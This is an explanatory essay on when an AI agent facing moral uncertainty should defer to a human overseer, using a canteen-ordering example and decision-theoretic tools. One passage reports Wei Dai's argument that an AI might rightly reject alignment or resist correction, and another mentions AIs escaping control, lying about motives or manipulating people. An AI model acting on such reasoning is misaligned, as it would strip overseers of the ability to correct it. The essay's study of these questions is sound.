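# Testing whether rival ethical theories would change an AI agent's action

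## What is the test, and what problem does it address?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions for someone, such as placing orders or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Some of its choices depend on moral questions about which thoughtful people disagree. One way to handle such a choice is to leave the moral question open and check whether the rival answers would lead to different actions. If they would all lead to the same action, the agent can take it; otherwise, it may have a reason to ask a human.

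Suppose an AI agent orders lunch for an office canteen and must choose between a fish dish and a plant-based one. The dishes cost the same, and the diners somewhat prefer the fish. The agent knows how the fish lived and died, but not whether a fish's suffering matters morally. The diners disagree about this, and so do philosophers.

On one view, suffering counts no matter whose it is, and a slightly nicer lunch cannot make up for what the fish go through, while on another, only human interests count, so the agent should order what the diners like. A moral theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong, such as utilitarianism (the right action is the one that produces the most well-being) or an ethics of duties. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) treat single contested considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, in the same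 way as complete theories. The moral standing of fish is one such consideration.

The agent's uncertainty here is moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts that bear on a choice. Even if a biologist answered every factual question, including the hard one of whether a cod feels pain, it would still be a moral question whether such pain gives anyone a reason to order something else. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She can know exactly what the money would do and still not know whether she is obligated to give it away.

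An agent in this position may have more credence in some theories than in others, where credence is degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. Some theories only rank the options, while others also imply roughly how much more choiceworthy one option is than another. In the canteen, the fish is slightly more choiceworthy than the plants on the humans-only view, but much less so on the view that all suffering counts. Deferral means leaving the decision to a human, called the overseer, who here is the canteen manager.

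### Does deferral solve the problem?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has long raised a much larger version of the canteen's problem. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on getting the right answers to many philosophical questions that humans cannot yet answer. If so, AI systems could work as their engineers intended and the future could still be much worse than it might have been, because people or their AI systems acted on mistaken philosophical views.

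A natural reply is that the AI can leave these questions to people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized Dai's argument in the discussion under the post. He accepted it as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, since a great deal of value is at risk, but he did not accept that a fairly good future requires enormous philosophical progress. He was most optimistic about an outcome in which researchers solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and enough overseers care about the hard questions to work them out eventually. Dai responded by pointing to another of his posts, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, about how AI systems might corrupt human values, by accident or on purpose. He wrote that much more philosophical progress would be one way to deal with those problems, and that he did not see many others.

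Shah and Dai can agree that deferral moves the question from the machine to a person. Shah's hope depends on overseers who are interested in the question and have sound judgement about it. Dai doubts that their judgement will stay sound while AI systems shape what they read and believe. There is some reason for hope, because an assistant with no philosophical position to promote could lay out the positions on a question, the objections to each and the replies. But objections to objections multiply fast, people who have read the same literature still disagree, and somebody has to judge which lines of argument deserve attention. Deferral therefore postpones the philosophical problem. This is very useful when the decision is next week's menu and the manager can change her mind, but less useful when nobody can undo the decision.

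In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai later argued that an AI that takes philosophy seriously cannot be sure it ought to be aligned with humans at all. No account of metaethics, the study of what values and moral claims are, has won general agreement, so a competent thinker, human or artificial, ought to be uncertain about it. Some of the accounts still under consideration imply that serving human wishes could be wrong. For example, if there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants, an AI should presumably follow them where they conflict with what its users want. Dai sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction. If the AI has better judgement than its overseers, it will often have to accept corrections that are mistaken about very important matters, and he finds it hard to say what would justify or motivate that.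 He says he is still unsure how far to revise his expectations in light of this argument.

One commenter replied that Dai may be picturing a single agent that performs every function. Developers might instead build separate systems: some that do philosophical research without applying it to themselves, some that plan on behalf of people and institutions, and tools that follow instructions and attempt no philosophy. The commenter said it was unclear whether the conflict would remain if the functions were separated this way.

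An agent that checks whether rival theories disagree falls somewhere between these types. It must know the theories and apply them competently to a case, so it cannot be a tool that does no philosophy. But it does not have to decide which theory is true or act on its own conclusion against the overseer's. Dai's conflict is therefore less acute for such an agent, provided it remains willing to hand over the decision. The wider question remains open. Dai's 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, still covered whether people must solve metaphilosophy (roughly, work out what makes philosophical reasoning good) before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

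### When an AI can ask, and when it cannot

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith argues that humans need to settle less in advance. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, but wrote the essay in his own name. He agrees that AIs will have to do philosophy, because they will need to extend human concepts such as honesty and harm to situations unlike any people have faced. He wants them to do it in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, but he denies that anyone has to solve the great philosophical questions first, or even know what solving them would look like.

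Carlsmith's reasoning is partly that the worst things an AI could do are easy to classify. Nobody needs a subtle theory to see that an AI should not kill everyone, copy itself out of its developers' control or lie about its motives. Many other philosophical mistakes are survivable, and people make them all the time, for instance about whether a remark was dishonest. Borderline cases may also matter less because they are borderline. Someone who values life need not care very much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program counts as alive. When a well-behaved AI is unsure how to handle a philosophical issue, Carlsmith thinks that in many cases it may well be able to "just ask us".

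He then explains where asking breaks down, using manipulation as his main example. If AIs came to manipulate people systematically, he thinks, that could be a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. Yet people have only a rough idea of where acceptable influence ends. Brainwashing is clearly over the line, but emotional rhetoric is hard to place. An AI that sincerely wants to avoid manipulating anyone will face such cases constantly, because it will be able to predict and steer human reactions far better than a parent or an advertiser can. It may not be able to ask, for any of three reasons:

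- Humans may be unable to understand the case. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, weighing up some interaction that involves a million bots and a very complex data structure, with no way to explain it to a human.
- There may be no time to get an answer, even from humans who would understand the question.
- The wording may decide the answer. The AI can foresee that one presentation of the case will produce one answer and another presentation the opposite, so in choosing how to ask, it already faces the question about manipulation that it wanted to put.

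The canteen agent will have no trouble making itself understood, but it may well run out of time to consult the manager if the supplier stops taking orders at noon and she is in a meeting. An employer can give the agent more time by having it order further ahead. The wording of the question can also affect her answer, even when the subject is lunch. The manager may say no when asked whether the canteen should pay for animals to suffer, and also when asked whether it should drop the dish most diners prefer. There is no comparable fix for this, since every question has to be worded somehow. Trying several versions to see whether the answers agree would help, but the agent would still be choosing the versions.

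Carlsmith expects similar difficulties with honesty and with policy decisions that humans cannot easily understand, such as the early rules for settling space, where a wrong answer might become permanent. In such cases, an agent can discover that the theories disagree but have nobody who can usefully advise it. It then has to choose under moral uncertainty itself, so it needs more than a rule for deferral.

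### The disagreement test

An agent that can ask the manager needs a rule for when to do so. If it never asked, it would decide the moral standing of fish for the canteen. Asking about every order would save the manager no work, and she would soon start approving the agent's requests without reading them.

The disagreement test provides part of the rule. The agent lists its options and the moral theories it considers plausible, then works out which options each theory permits, given the facts as it understands them. An option is permissible on a theory when no available option is more choiceworthy, which is the definition MacAskill and colleagues generally use. If some option is permissible on every theory, the agent can take it without knowing which theory is correct. The theories disagree about the action exactly when no such option exists. A theory that ranks the two dishes equally permits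 both, so adding it to the list cannot create a disagreement.

Disagreement about the action is necessary but not sufficient for deferral over moral uncertainty. If every plausible answer to the moral question leads to the same order, the manager cannot change the order by picking one of those answers. Even when the answers lead to different orders, the difference may be too small to be worth the manager's time, or her reply may come too late, so the agent must separately calculate whether asking is worthwhile. An agent may also have to consult someone for other reasons, such as lacking authority to spend the money or being unsure whether a diner has an allergy, and agreement among moral theories does not remove those reasons.

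On Wednesday the diners prefer the fish, and the theories recommend different dishes. Suppose that on Thursday the plant dish is a curry that the diners like better than the fish. The humans-only view now favours the curry because people will enjoy it more. The view that all suffering counts favours it for that reason and because it spares the fish suffering. The agent orders the curry without consulting anyone, although the moral status of fish is still unsettled.

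The test asks whether rival ethical theories would recommend different actions, which is a separate question from whether an issue is philosophical or which theory is true. An agent that deferred on every philosophical question would have gone to the manager on both days, and on Thursday she could have spent the morning on the ethics of fishing and still ordered the same curry. The search for the true theory has no end in sight, and on Thursday even finding it would not have changed the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also locates the practical problem of moral uncertainty in choices where different moral principles recommend different actions.

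The idea that people can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on why is older than AI agents. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, notes that a number of philosophers hoped to draw robust practical lessons despite widespread moral disagreement, but argues that they drew them too simply. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues describe the clearest case for letting agreement guide action. If every theory in which you have any credence forbids option A and permits option B, there is an important consideration against choosing A. They add that this holds even if the true moral theory requires A. An agent can therefore pass the test and still do wrong if its list of theories omits the true one.

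Some philosophers deny that what we ought to do depends on our moral uncertainty. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls externalism, what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on your beliefs about the facts, but never on your beliefs about morality. Brian Weatherson argues that people who are guided by their moral beliefs care about rightness as such, when they should care about the things that matter, which in the canteen example would be the fish and the diners. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs settled what we ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, and she holds that it is not. The usual reply is that people have to decide somehow, and nobody can simply look up the true principles. Defenders of the disagreement test can also reply that it is a rule about who should decide. A manager who was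 certain of the moral truth about fish could still want an agent that lacked her certainty to bring the question to her.

Brian Hedden defends externalism by arguing that any decision rule sensitive to moral beliefs must compare the stakes according to one theory with the stakes according to another, and that nobody can make such comparisons. The plain disagreement test does not need them, because the agent compares options only within each theory. The agent does need them to judge how serious a disagreement is after finding one.

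## How is the comparison of theories carried out?

Decision analysts often have to make a recommendation while they are unsure of the numbers behind it, so they vary an uncertain input, recalculate and see whether the recommendation changes. The disagreement test applies this method, called sensitivity analysis, to moral inputs. A textbook on LibreTexts, a library of open course materials, gives the example of an oil company deciding whether to drill. The analyst changes the probability of a dry hole, holds everything else fixed and sees how the expected value of drilling changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a producing well earns £3 million and a dry hole loses £1 million. Drilling then has a positive expected value as long as the probability of a dry hole is below 0.75. If the company's geologists disagree about whether that probability is 0.4 or 0.6, the expected value is positive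 either way, so the company can drill without settling the disagreement.

The value at which the recommendation changes, here 0.75, is the switch point. Health economists call the search for it threshold analysis, according to *Sensitivity analysis* (2016), a glossary entry from the consultancy YHEC. British government guidance uses the term "switching value", which Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching value* traces through two editions of the Treasury's manual on appraising public spending. As the course slides *Deterministic, Threshold and Scenario Analyses* point out, threshold analysis does not show how plausible the switch point is, so the analyst also needs some idea of the range in which the input could lie.

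Economists already test whether varying some moral inputs changes a recommendation. The best climate policy depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts because it comes later, and people disagree about that rate partly for moral reasons. In *Optimal climate policy including animal welfare, and methods for quantifying animal wellbeing*, Budolfson and Spears describe it as best practice to run a climate model with the whole range of widely defended rates and check whether the recommended policy changes. They propose doing the same for animal wellbeing. They use neuron counts to give five estimates of how much wellbeing a year of an animal's life can contain, and they advise checking whether the decision changes across all five rather than picking one. For fish, the highest estimate is about 0.00009 of a human year, another is less than a hundred-millionth,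 and one is zero.

### Filling in the table

Applied to moral theories, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the available options.
2. List the plausible theories, with a credence in each. (People also disagree about which theories belong on the list.)
3. Fill in a verdict table, with a row for each option, a column for each theory and the theory's assessment of the option in each cell.
4. Look for an option that no theory rejects, and take it if there is one.
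5. If there is none, work out which option the credences favour overall, and find the switch points at which that would change.

*Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on how an artificial agent might adjust its moral credences to the situation, also starts with a set of theories, a credence in each, and each theory's evaluation of every action.

*Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*, by Michael Aird writing as MichaelA (2020), works through an example in which a shopper called Devon chooses between a fish curry and a tofu curry. The example's figures suit the canteen case, which adapts it to an AI agent.

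The fish dish gives the diners 10 units of enjoyment and the plant dish gives them 5. Producing the fish dish causes 1,000 units of fish suffering. As applied here, the view that all suffering counts gives a fish's unit a tenth of the weight of a human's, so the fish dish scores 10 − (1,000 × 0.1) = −90. On the humans-only view it scores 10. The plant dish harms no fish, so it scores 5 on both views.

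| Option | All suffering counts (credence 0.25) | Only humans count (credence 0.75) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | −90 | 10 | −15 |
| Plants | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No option passes step 4, because the all-suffering view rejects the fish and the humans-only view rejects the plants. The last column is the sum of the scores, each weighted by the credence in its theory. For the fish this is 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15. The plants score higher, even though the agent thinks the fish is three times as likely to be the right order, because ordering the wrong dish loses 95 points on the all-suffering view and only 5 on the humans-only view.

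Let *p* be the credence in the all-suffering view. The expected choiceworthiness of the fish is −90*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 100*p*, and that of the plants is 5 whatever *p* is. The fish therefore scores higher only if *p* is below 0.05, which is the switch point. More generally, when two theories disagree about two options, the switch point is the smaller stake divided by the sum of the stakes, here 5 / (5 + 95). If the credence in the higher-stakes theory is above this point, the option that theory ranks higher has the greater expected choiceworthiness.

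The agent's credence of 0.25 does not need to be exact, because it is well above 0.05. If someone persuaded the agent to lower it to 0.15 or raise it to 0.9, the order would stay the same.

The result is more sensitive to another moral input, the weight of a fish's suffering. With the credence held at 0.25, the two dishes tie if the suffering counts for 20 instead of 100, a factor of five. The non-zero estimates for fish in Budolfson and Spears differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Those estimates concern a species' capacity for wellbeing, so they don't directly give the suffering behind one meal, but they show that the defensible range for an input like this can be far wider than a factor of five.

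The calculation also assumes that the two columns are on the same scale. They are here, because the diners' enjoyment has the same value on both views, which fixes the size of a point. Other pairs of theories have no such common element. MacAskill and colleagues try to find one for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so one might use the value of saving a life to convert between them. Suppose the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's total years. Nine more years are worth 9 to the utilitarian whoever receives them, but to the prioritarian they are worth 1 for a sixteen-year-old and about 0.5 for a sixty-four-year-old, so the exchange rate differs by a factor of nearly two depending on whose life is used to set it.

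For theories that give amounts but share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting. To give equally credible theories equal influence, the agent rescales each theory's scores so that their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the same for every theory. It then calculates expected choiceworthiness as before. With only two options, the rescaling makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so whichever option has more than half of the credence behind it wins. If the agent treated the canteen's two views as incomparable, the switch point would move from 0.05 to 0.5 and the agent would order the fish.

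The same credences can therefore support either dish, depending on whether the theories share a scale. The finding in step 4 that the theories disagree holds in both cases.

### When theories only rank the options

Some theories only rank options. The draft *Introduction to moral uncertainty* gives the example of a Kantian theory on which lying is worse than not lying, but not by any particular amount. Expected choiceworthiness can't be calculated with such a theory, because there are no amounts to multiply by the credences.

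MacAskill and colleagues use the case of Julia to show what remains possible. Julia is a judge who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent of murder. A crowd outside wants him convicted. If she acquits him, the crowd will riot and several people will die. If she calls for a retrial, another court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely. If she convicts him, everyone will go home peacefully. Her credence is 35 per cent in a form of utilitarianism, 34 per cent in a form of common-sense morality and 31 per cent in a deontological (duty-based) theory.

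| Verdict | Utilitarian (0.35) | Common sense (0.34) | Deontological (0.31) | Weighted Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | −0.60 |
| Retrial | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 0.68 |
| Innocent | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | −0.08 |

Step 4 works as before, since it uses only the top-ranked option in each column. Each verdict ranks first under one theory, so none is permissible under all three. Rankings would also let Julia eliminate any option that ranks below the same rival under every theory, but none of the three verdicts does.

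If Julia followed the theory she finds most credible, she would convict a man she believes is innocent. Utilitarianism leads by one percentage point, so moving slightly more than half a point of credence from it to common sense would change her verdict to a retrial. MacAskill and colleagues object that this approach ignores everything except the most credible theory's top-ranked option. Julia is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and she has 65 per cent credence in theories that rank a conviction last.

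They propose the Borda rule from voting theory. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. With three options and no ties, first place scores 2, second place 0 and third place −2. Julia multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds the results. For the retrial, the sum is 0.35 × 0 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.68, the highest of the three options.

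This result also has switch points, which can be calculated from the scores. Acquittal overtakes the retrial only when credence in the deontological theory exceeds 0.5, well above 0.31. For a conviction, the switch point depends on which theory loses credence as utilitarianism gains it. If Julia takes all the extra credence from common sense, a conviction wins once utilitarianism reaches about 0.56, but if she takes it all from the deontological theory, a conviction never wins, even when that theory's credence falls to zero. Credences must sum to 1, so, as *Accounting for Context* notes, lowering one may require raising another. With three or more theories, a switch point for a single credence therefore means little unless the agent also states how it adjusted the others.

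Any voting rule that elects the winner of every head-to-head contest would also choose a retrial, which beats a conviction by 65 to 35 and an acquittal by 69 to 31. MacAskill and colleagues reject such rules because an agent using one could become more confident in a theory and, as a result, act less as that theory recommends. In their example, a military commander has four options and credence in five theories. When she raises her credence in one theory from 1/16 to 5/20, the option recommended by a simple rule of this kind changes to one that the theory ranks lower. The Borda rule never has this effect when all the theories only rank options.

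However, Christian Tarsney, whom MichaelA quotes in the discussion under his post, argues that the Borda rule is arbitrary unless hidden amounts lie behind the rankings. The rule treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third, but a theory that only ranks options does not support this. The 0.68 is therefore a way to reach a decision and does not measure how much better a retrial is.

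### How the options are described

The agent writes the table's rows, and how it describes the options can create an agreement or a conflict between theories. Suppose the canteen agent must send the company's directors a quarterly report on its purchases. If the options are "send the report" and "do not send it", every theory may favour sending it. But on the all-suffering view the agent should perhaps tell the directors how the fish died, while on the humans-only view a page about fish may only waste their time. Once the agent splits "send the report" into the versions it could actually send, the theories disagree. The table must therefore include at least every detail of the action the agent is about to take that matters under any theory on the list.

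A conflict can also be false for the opposite reason, because an option is missing. Suppose the supplier also sells a bean stew that the diners like as much as the fish, so that it scores 10 on both views. The fish and the stew are then equally acceptable on the humans-only view, and the stew is better on the all-suffering view, so the agent can order the stew without asking anyone. If the agent had read only the first page of the catalogue, it would have taken a moral dilemma to the manager that a better search would have removed. Searching for another option is often easier than settling a question in ethics, so it makes sense to search before declaring a conflict.

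Not every compromise removes the conflict. Every theory ranks Julia's retrial first or second, but utilitarianism and the deontological theory each rank another option above it. If her list held only conviction and acquittal, adding a retrial would give her a better choice, but the theories would still disagree.

The way options are described can affect the scoring rules in ways that it does not affect step 4. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a bystander who sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing, flick a switch that sends the train towards one person, or push a large man into its path. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 30 per cent in each of two Kantian theories, both of which favour doing nothing. Under the Borda rule, flicking the switch wins with 50 points (counting credences as percentages) against 40 for doing nothing. Now suppose that the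 switch can go left or right with the same result. If she lists these as two options, doing nothing rises to 60 while each way of flicking the switch stays at 50, so doing nothing wins even though nothing of moral importance has changed.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, called a measure, which is divided when the option is split. Flicking the switch then wins under both descriptions. This fix requires the agent to decide how large each option is to begin with. Step 4 does not need it, because copying a row cannot change whether some row is permissible in every column.

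Removing an option can also change the winner, even when nobody would have chosen it. In another of their cases, a manager has three applicants for a job:

- Applicant A is a single mother with no other prospect of work.
- Applicant B is the best qualified and comes from a privileged background.
- Applicant C is a young Black man from a poor family who has other offers.

If an agent has 30 per cent credence in a view that ranks three options A, B, C, 30 per cent in one that ranks them B, C, A and 40 per cent in one that ranks them C, A, B, the Borda rule selects C. If A is removed, B beats C by 60 per cent to 40. MacAskill and colleagues say they are not sure how strong an objection this is. They keep the rule partly because the alternative, scoring each option against every conceivable option, would be nearly impossible to carry out. An AI agent that discards unpromising options early to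 save time may therefore change which of the remaining options ranks first.

### Why the facts and the theories have to vary together

The canteen table leaves out uncertainty about the facts. MichaelA includes it by applying the theories to outcomes and weighting each outcome by its probability. In his example, the chance of causing the harm to fish is 80 per cent for buying the fish dish and 10 per cent for buying the plant dish. The first figure is below 100 per cent because one order may not affect how many fish anyone catches. Greatly enjoying the meal is worth 10 points, and its probability is 95 per cent for the fish dish and 50 per cent for the plant dish. The expected choiceworthiness is now −10.5 for the fish dish and 2.5 for the plant dish. If an act is wrong in itself according to a theory, as lying is according to some theories, the relevant outcome is that the agent has performed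 the act, and its probability is 1.

The plants still win, but how firmly? Suppose that the credence in the all-suffering view could plausibly be as low as 0.1, and the chance that the fish order causes harm could be as low as 0.4. Testing one input at a time gives a reassuring answer:

| Credence in the all-suffering view | Chance that the fish order causes harm | Fish | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
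| 0.25 | 0.8 | −10.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

Lowering either input alone leaves the plants ahead, but lowering both makes the fish the better order. The two inputs are multiplied together, so the credence at which the better order changes depends on the chance of harm. It is about 0.06 when that chance is 0.8 and 0.15 when it is 0.4. The canteen could therefore order the wrong dish even if a philosopher who tested only the credences and a fisheries expert who tested only the facts each correctly reported that their own uncertainty makes no difference.

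The problem gets worse as inputs are added. Saltelli (2016), a statistician who has long criticised one-at-a-time testing, reports that this method leaves 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored when there are ten inputs. He recommends spreading the test points as evenly as possible over all the combinations. In the canteen example, suppose that every credence from 0.1 to 0.4 and every chance of harm from 0.4 to 0.95 is equally plausible, with the other figures fixed. The fish then ranks first in about 2 per cent of the combinations, which is more useful to know than only that the recommendation can change.

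New facts can also change the recommended action by reordering a theory's ranking, even if every moral credence stays the same. MichaelA returns to Julia's case and replaces her certainties with probabilities of about 90 per cent for a riot if she acquits and about 30 per cent for a riot after a later acquittal. He then stipulates that utilitarianism and common sense both rank an acquittal above a retrial, and the Borda rule switches from a retrial to an acquittal. His riot figures do not obviously support the new utilitarian ranking, since a riot remains about three times as likely if she acquits now. But acquittal would still win, with a score of 0.6 against 0 for the retrial, if only the common-sense ranking changed to put acquittal first and retrial second.

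An agent that averages over states of the world within each theory before comparing the theories can run into a problem, which MacAskill and colleagues credit to Tarsney. Suppose that one theory favours option A, and a rival theory favours A in one state of the world and C in another. After averaging, the rival's scores may be nearly level, with C slightly ahead. Variance voting then stretches that slight lead until it counts as much as the other theory's strong support for A, and C can win. In their example, the agent then rules out the state in which the rival theory favours A, and the winner changes from C to A even though the agent has lost a reason for choosing A. They tentatively propose taking the expectation over moral theories and states of the world jointly, although they admit that this overrides any moral theory with its own rule for handling risk.

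Treating the inputs jointly also means that the agent doesn't have to classify an uncertainty as empirical or moral, which it may be unable to do. *Introduction to moral uncertainty* observes that someone who asks whether a cod is conscious, which looks like a question for biologists, may really want to know whether it is conscious in a way that matters morally. The agent can give the answer a range and vary it along with the other inputs.

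## When is a disagreement worth putting to a human?

When the two moral views favour different dishes for the canteen, the manager's opinion could change the order. Whether it is worth interrupting her depends on how much her answer is likely to improve the order. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information.

MacAskill and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of Jonny, who has fifty ice creams to sell at a profit of $1 each. He can reserve a stall on the beach for $10. He will sell everything if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely. Reserving the stall has an expected value of 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × (−$10) = $15, so without a forecast he should reserve it. With a perfect forecast, he could reserve it only if the day will be sunny, and his expected value would be 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0 = $20. The forecast is therefore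 worth up to $5 to him.

All of that $5 comes from the rainy days, when the forecast saves him the fee. On a sunny day he reserves the stall with or without the forecast. If he could sell forty ice creams even in the rain, he would reserve the stall in any weather and the forecast would be worth nothing. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that, leaving aside benefits such as peace of mind, new information has positive expected value only if it might change what you do.

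Likewise, even when the two views disagree, the manager's answer about fish has no value unless it is convincing enough to change the order.

### Putting a value on moral information

As far as MacAskill and colleagues know, people had only ever used this method for empirical information. They propose using it for moral information too, by which they mean anything that ought to change your credence in at least one fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision you would make with it, minus the expected choiceworthiness of the decision you would make without it. In symbols:

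V = Σⱼ C(Iⱼ) × maxₐ (Σᵢ C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) × CWᵢ(a)) − maxₐ (Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a))

C(Iⱼ) is the agent's credence that it will receive answer j. C(Tᵢ) is its current credence in theory i, and C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) is what that credence would become after answer j. CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a under theory i, and maxₐ means taking the option with the highest total. The formula assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and does what it concludes it ought to do.

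Some philosophers dispute the foundations of this approach. Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined even on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. Russell (2021) argues in *The Value of Normative Information* that the value of moral information is inconsistent with the principle that learning empirical truths is valuable.

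In the main example in MacAskill and colleagues, the leader of a philanthropic foundation can give $10 million to malaria nets or to campaigns against caged egg production. She believes that every $100 spent on nets would provide one extra year of healthy life, and that every $100 spent on the campaigns would let 3,800 hens live outside cages for about a year each. She is 99 per cent certain that sparing a hen the cage has no moral value, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

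1. The nets provide $10 million ÷ $100 = 100,000 healthy years.
2. If hens matter at the stated rate, the campaigns are worth 100,000 × 3,800 ÷ 100 = 3.8 million healthy years. At 1 per cent credence, their expected value is 38,000, so without further information she funds the nets.
3. Suppose she could learn for certain whether hens matter. There is a 99 per cent chance that she would learn they do not and would fund the nets anyway, so the answer would gain her nothing.
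4. There is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch to the campaigns and gain 3.8 million − 0.1 million = 3.7 million healthy years.
5. The expected gain is 0.01 × 3.7 million = 37,000 healthy years. She can buy a healthy year for $100, so the answer is worth up to $3.7 million.

If her budget were fixed at $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million on the question and give away the rest. Such a small credence can matter this much because the campaigns would do 38 times as much good as the nets if hens count. The example assumes that the leader is certain of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and that a human year has the same value on both views, which gives the two columns a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues also distinguish the value of an answer from its price. The price could be far below $2.7 million if a week's reading would settle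 the question.

### Answers that may be wrong

Nobody can get a perfect answer to a moral question, so MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for an imperfect one. Suppose the leader studies the philosophical literature on animals and believes that majority opinion among philosophers is right 90 per cent of the time. The chance that the majority will favour the hens is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. Most of that is the chance of a false alarm, so finding a majority for the hens would raise her credence from 1 per cent to only 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or about 8.3 per cent. This is still enough to redirect the grant, because the campaigns become the better choice once her credence exceeds 100,000 ÷ 3.8 million, or about 2.6 per cent.

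| How often the philosophers are right | Her credence after a verdict for the hens | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% of the time | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% of the time | 2.9% | about $300,000 |
| 70% of the time | 2.3% | nothing |

At 70 per cent, a verdict in the hens' favour would still more than double her credence that they matter, but she would fund the nets anyway.

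The canteen agent can do the same calculation before it interrupts the manager. In its verdict table, the plants score 5 on both views, and the fish scores 10 if only humans count and −90 if all suffering counts. With 0.25 credence in the all-suffering view, the agent would order the plants without asking, for an expected score of 5. If it asked and the manager were always right, it would order the plants when she said all suffering counts and the fish when she said only humans count. Its expected score would then be 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.75, so a perfect answer is worth 8.75 − 5 = 3.75.

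Now suppose she is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time, whichever view is true. If she says that all suffering counts, the agent orders the plants, as it would have done without asking. Asking can therefore help only if the agent would switch to the fish when she says that only humans count. It should switch if that answer lowers its credence in the all-suffering view below the switch point of 0.05.

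| Step | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she says only humans count | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 |
| Credence in the all-suffering view after that answer | 0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.077 | 0.025 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.036 |
| Score of the fish at that credence | 10 − 7.7 = 2.3 | 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 |
| Better order | Plants, scoring 5 | Fish |
| Expected score with asking | 5 | 0.70 × 6.43 + 0.30 × 5 = 6.0 |
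| Value of asking | 0 | 1.0 |

The theories disagree in both columns, but only the more reliable manager is worth asking. A manager's answer can change the order only if she is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. The threshold is this high because, by trusting her, the agent would give up a safe dish and risk 95 points to gain 5.

Which mistakes she makes matters more than how often she is right overall. Suppose that when all suffering counts, she wrongly says that only humans count 2 per cent of the time, and when only humans count, she says so 60 per cent of the time. She is then right in only about 70 per cent of cases, but asking her is worth 0.75 × 0.6 × 5 − 0.25 × 0.02 × 95 ≈ 1.8, more than asking the manager who is right 90 per cent of the time. MacAskill and colleagues assume for simplicity that both kinds of error are equally likely, and leave open whether philosophical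 argument more often leads people to condemn innocent actions or to excuse wrong ones.

Whether a manager is worth asking also depends on the scale that links the theories. The manager who is right 80 per cent of the time was not worth asking when the two views shared a scale, but she is if the agent treats them as incomparable and uses variance voting. Its switch point is then 0.5, and it orders the fish by default. If she says that all suffering counts, the agent's credence in that view rises from 0.25 to 0.2 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57, which is above the switch point, so it changes the order.

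A factual question may be a better use of someone's time than a moral one. In the discussion under *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, MichaelA reported that the choice in his fish-curry model was most sensitive to a factual input, the amount of fish suffering the meal causes, and less sensitive to how much that suffering matters. Suppose the fish order has an 80 per cent chance of causing the harm listed in the canteen table. Asking the manager who is right 80 per cent of the time is still worth nothing, but asking a fisheries expert who knows for certain whether the order would cause the harm is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, because one time in five the agent would learn that it could order the fish without causing that harm.

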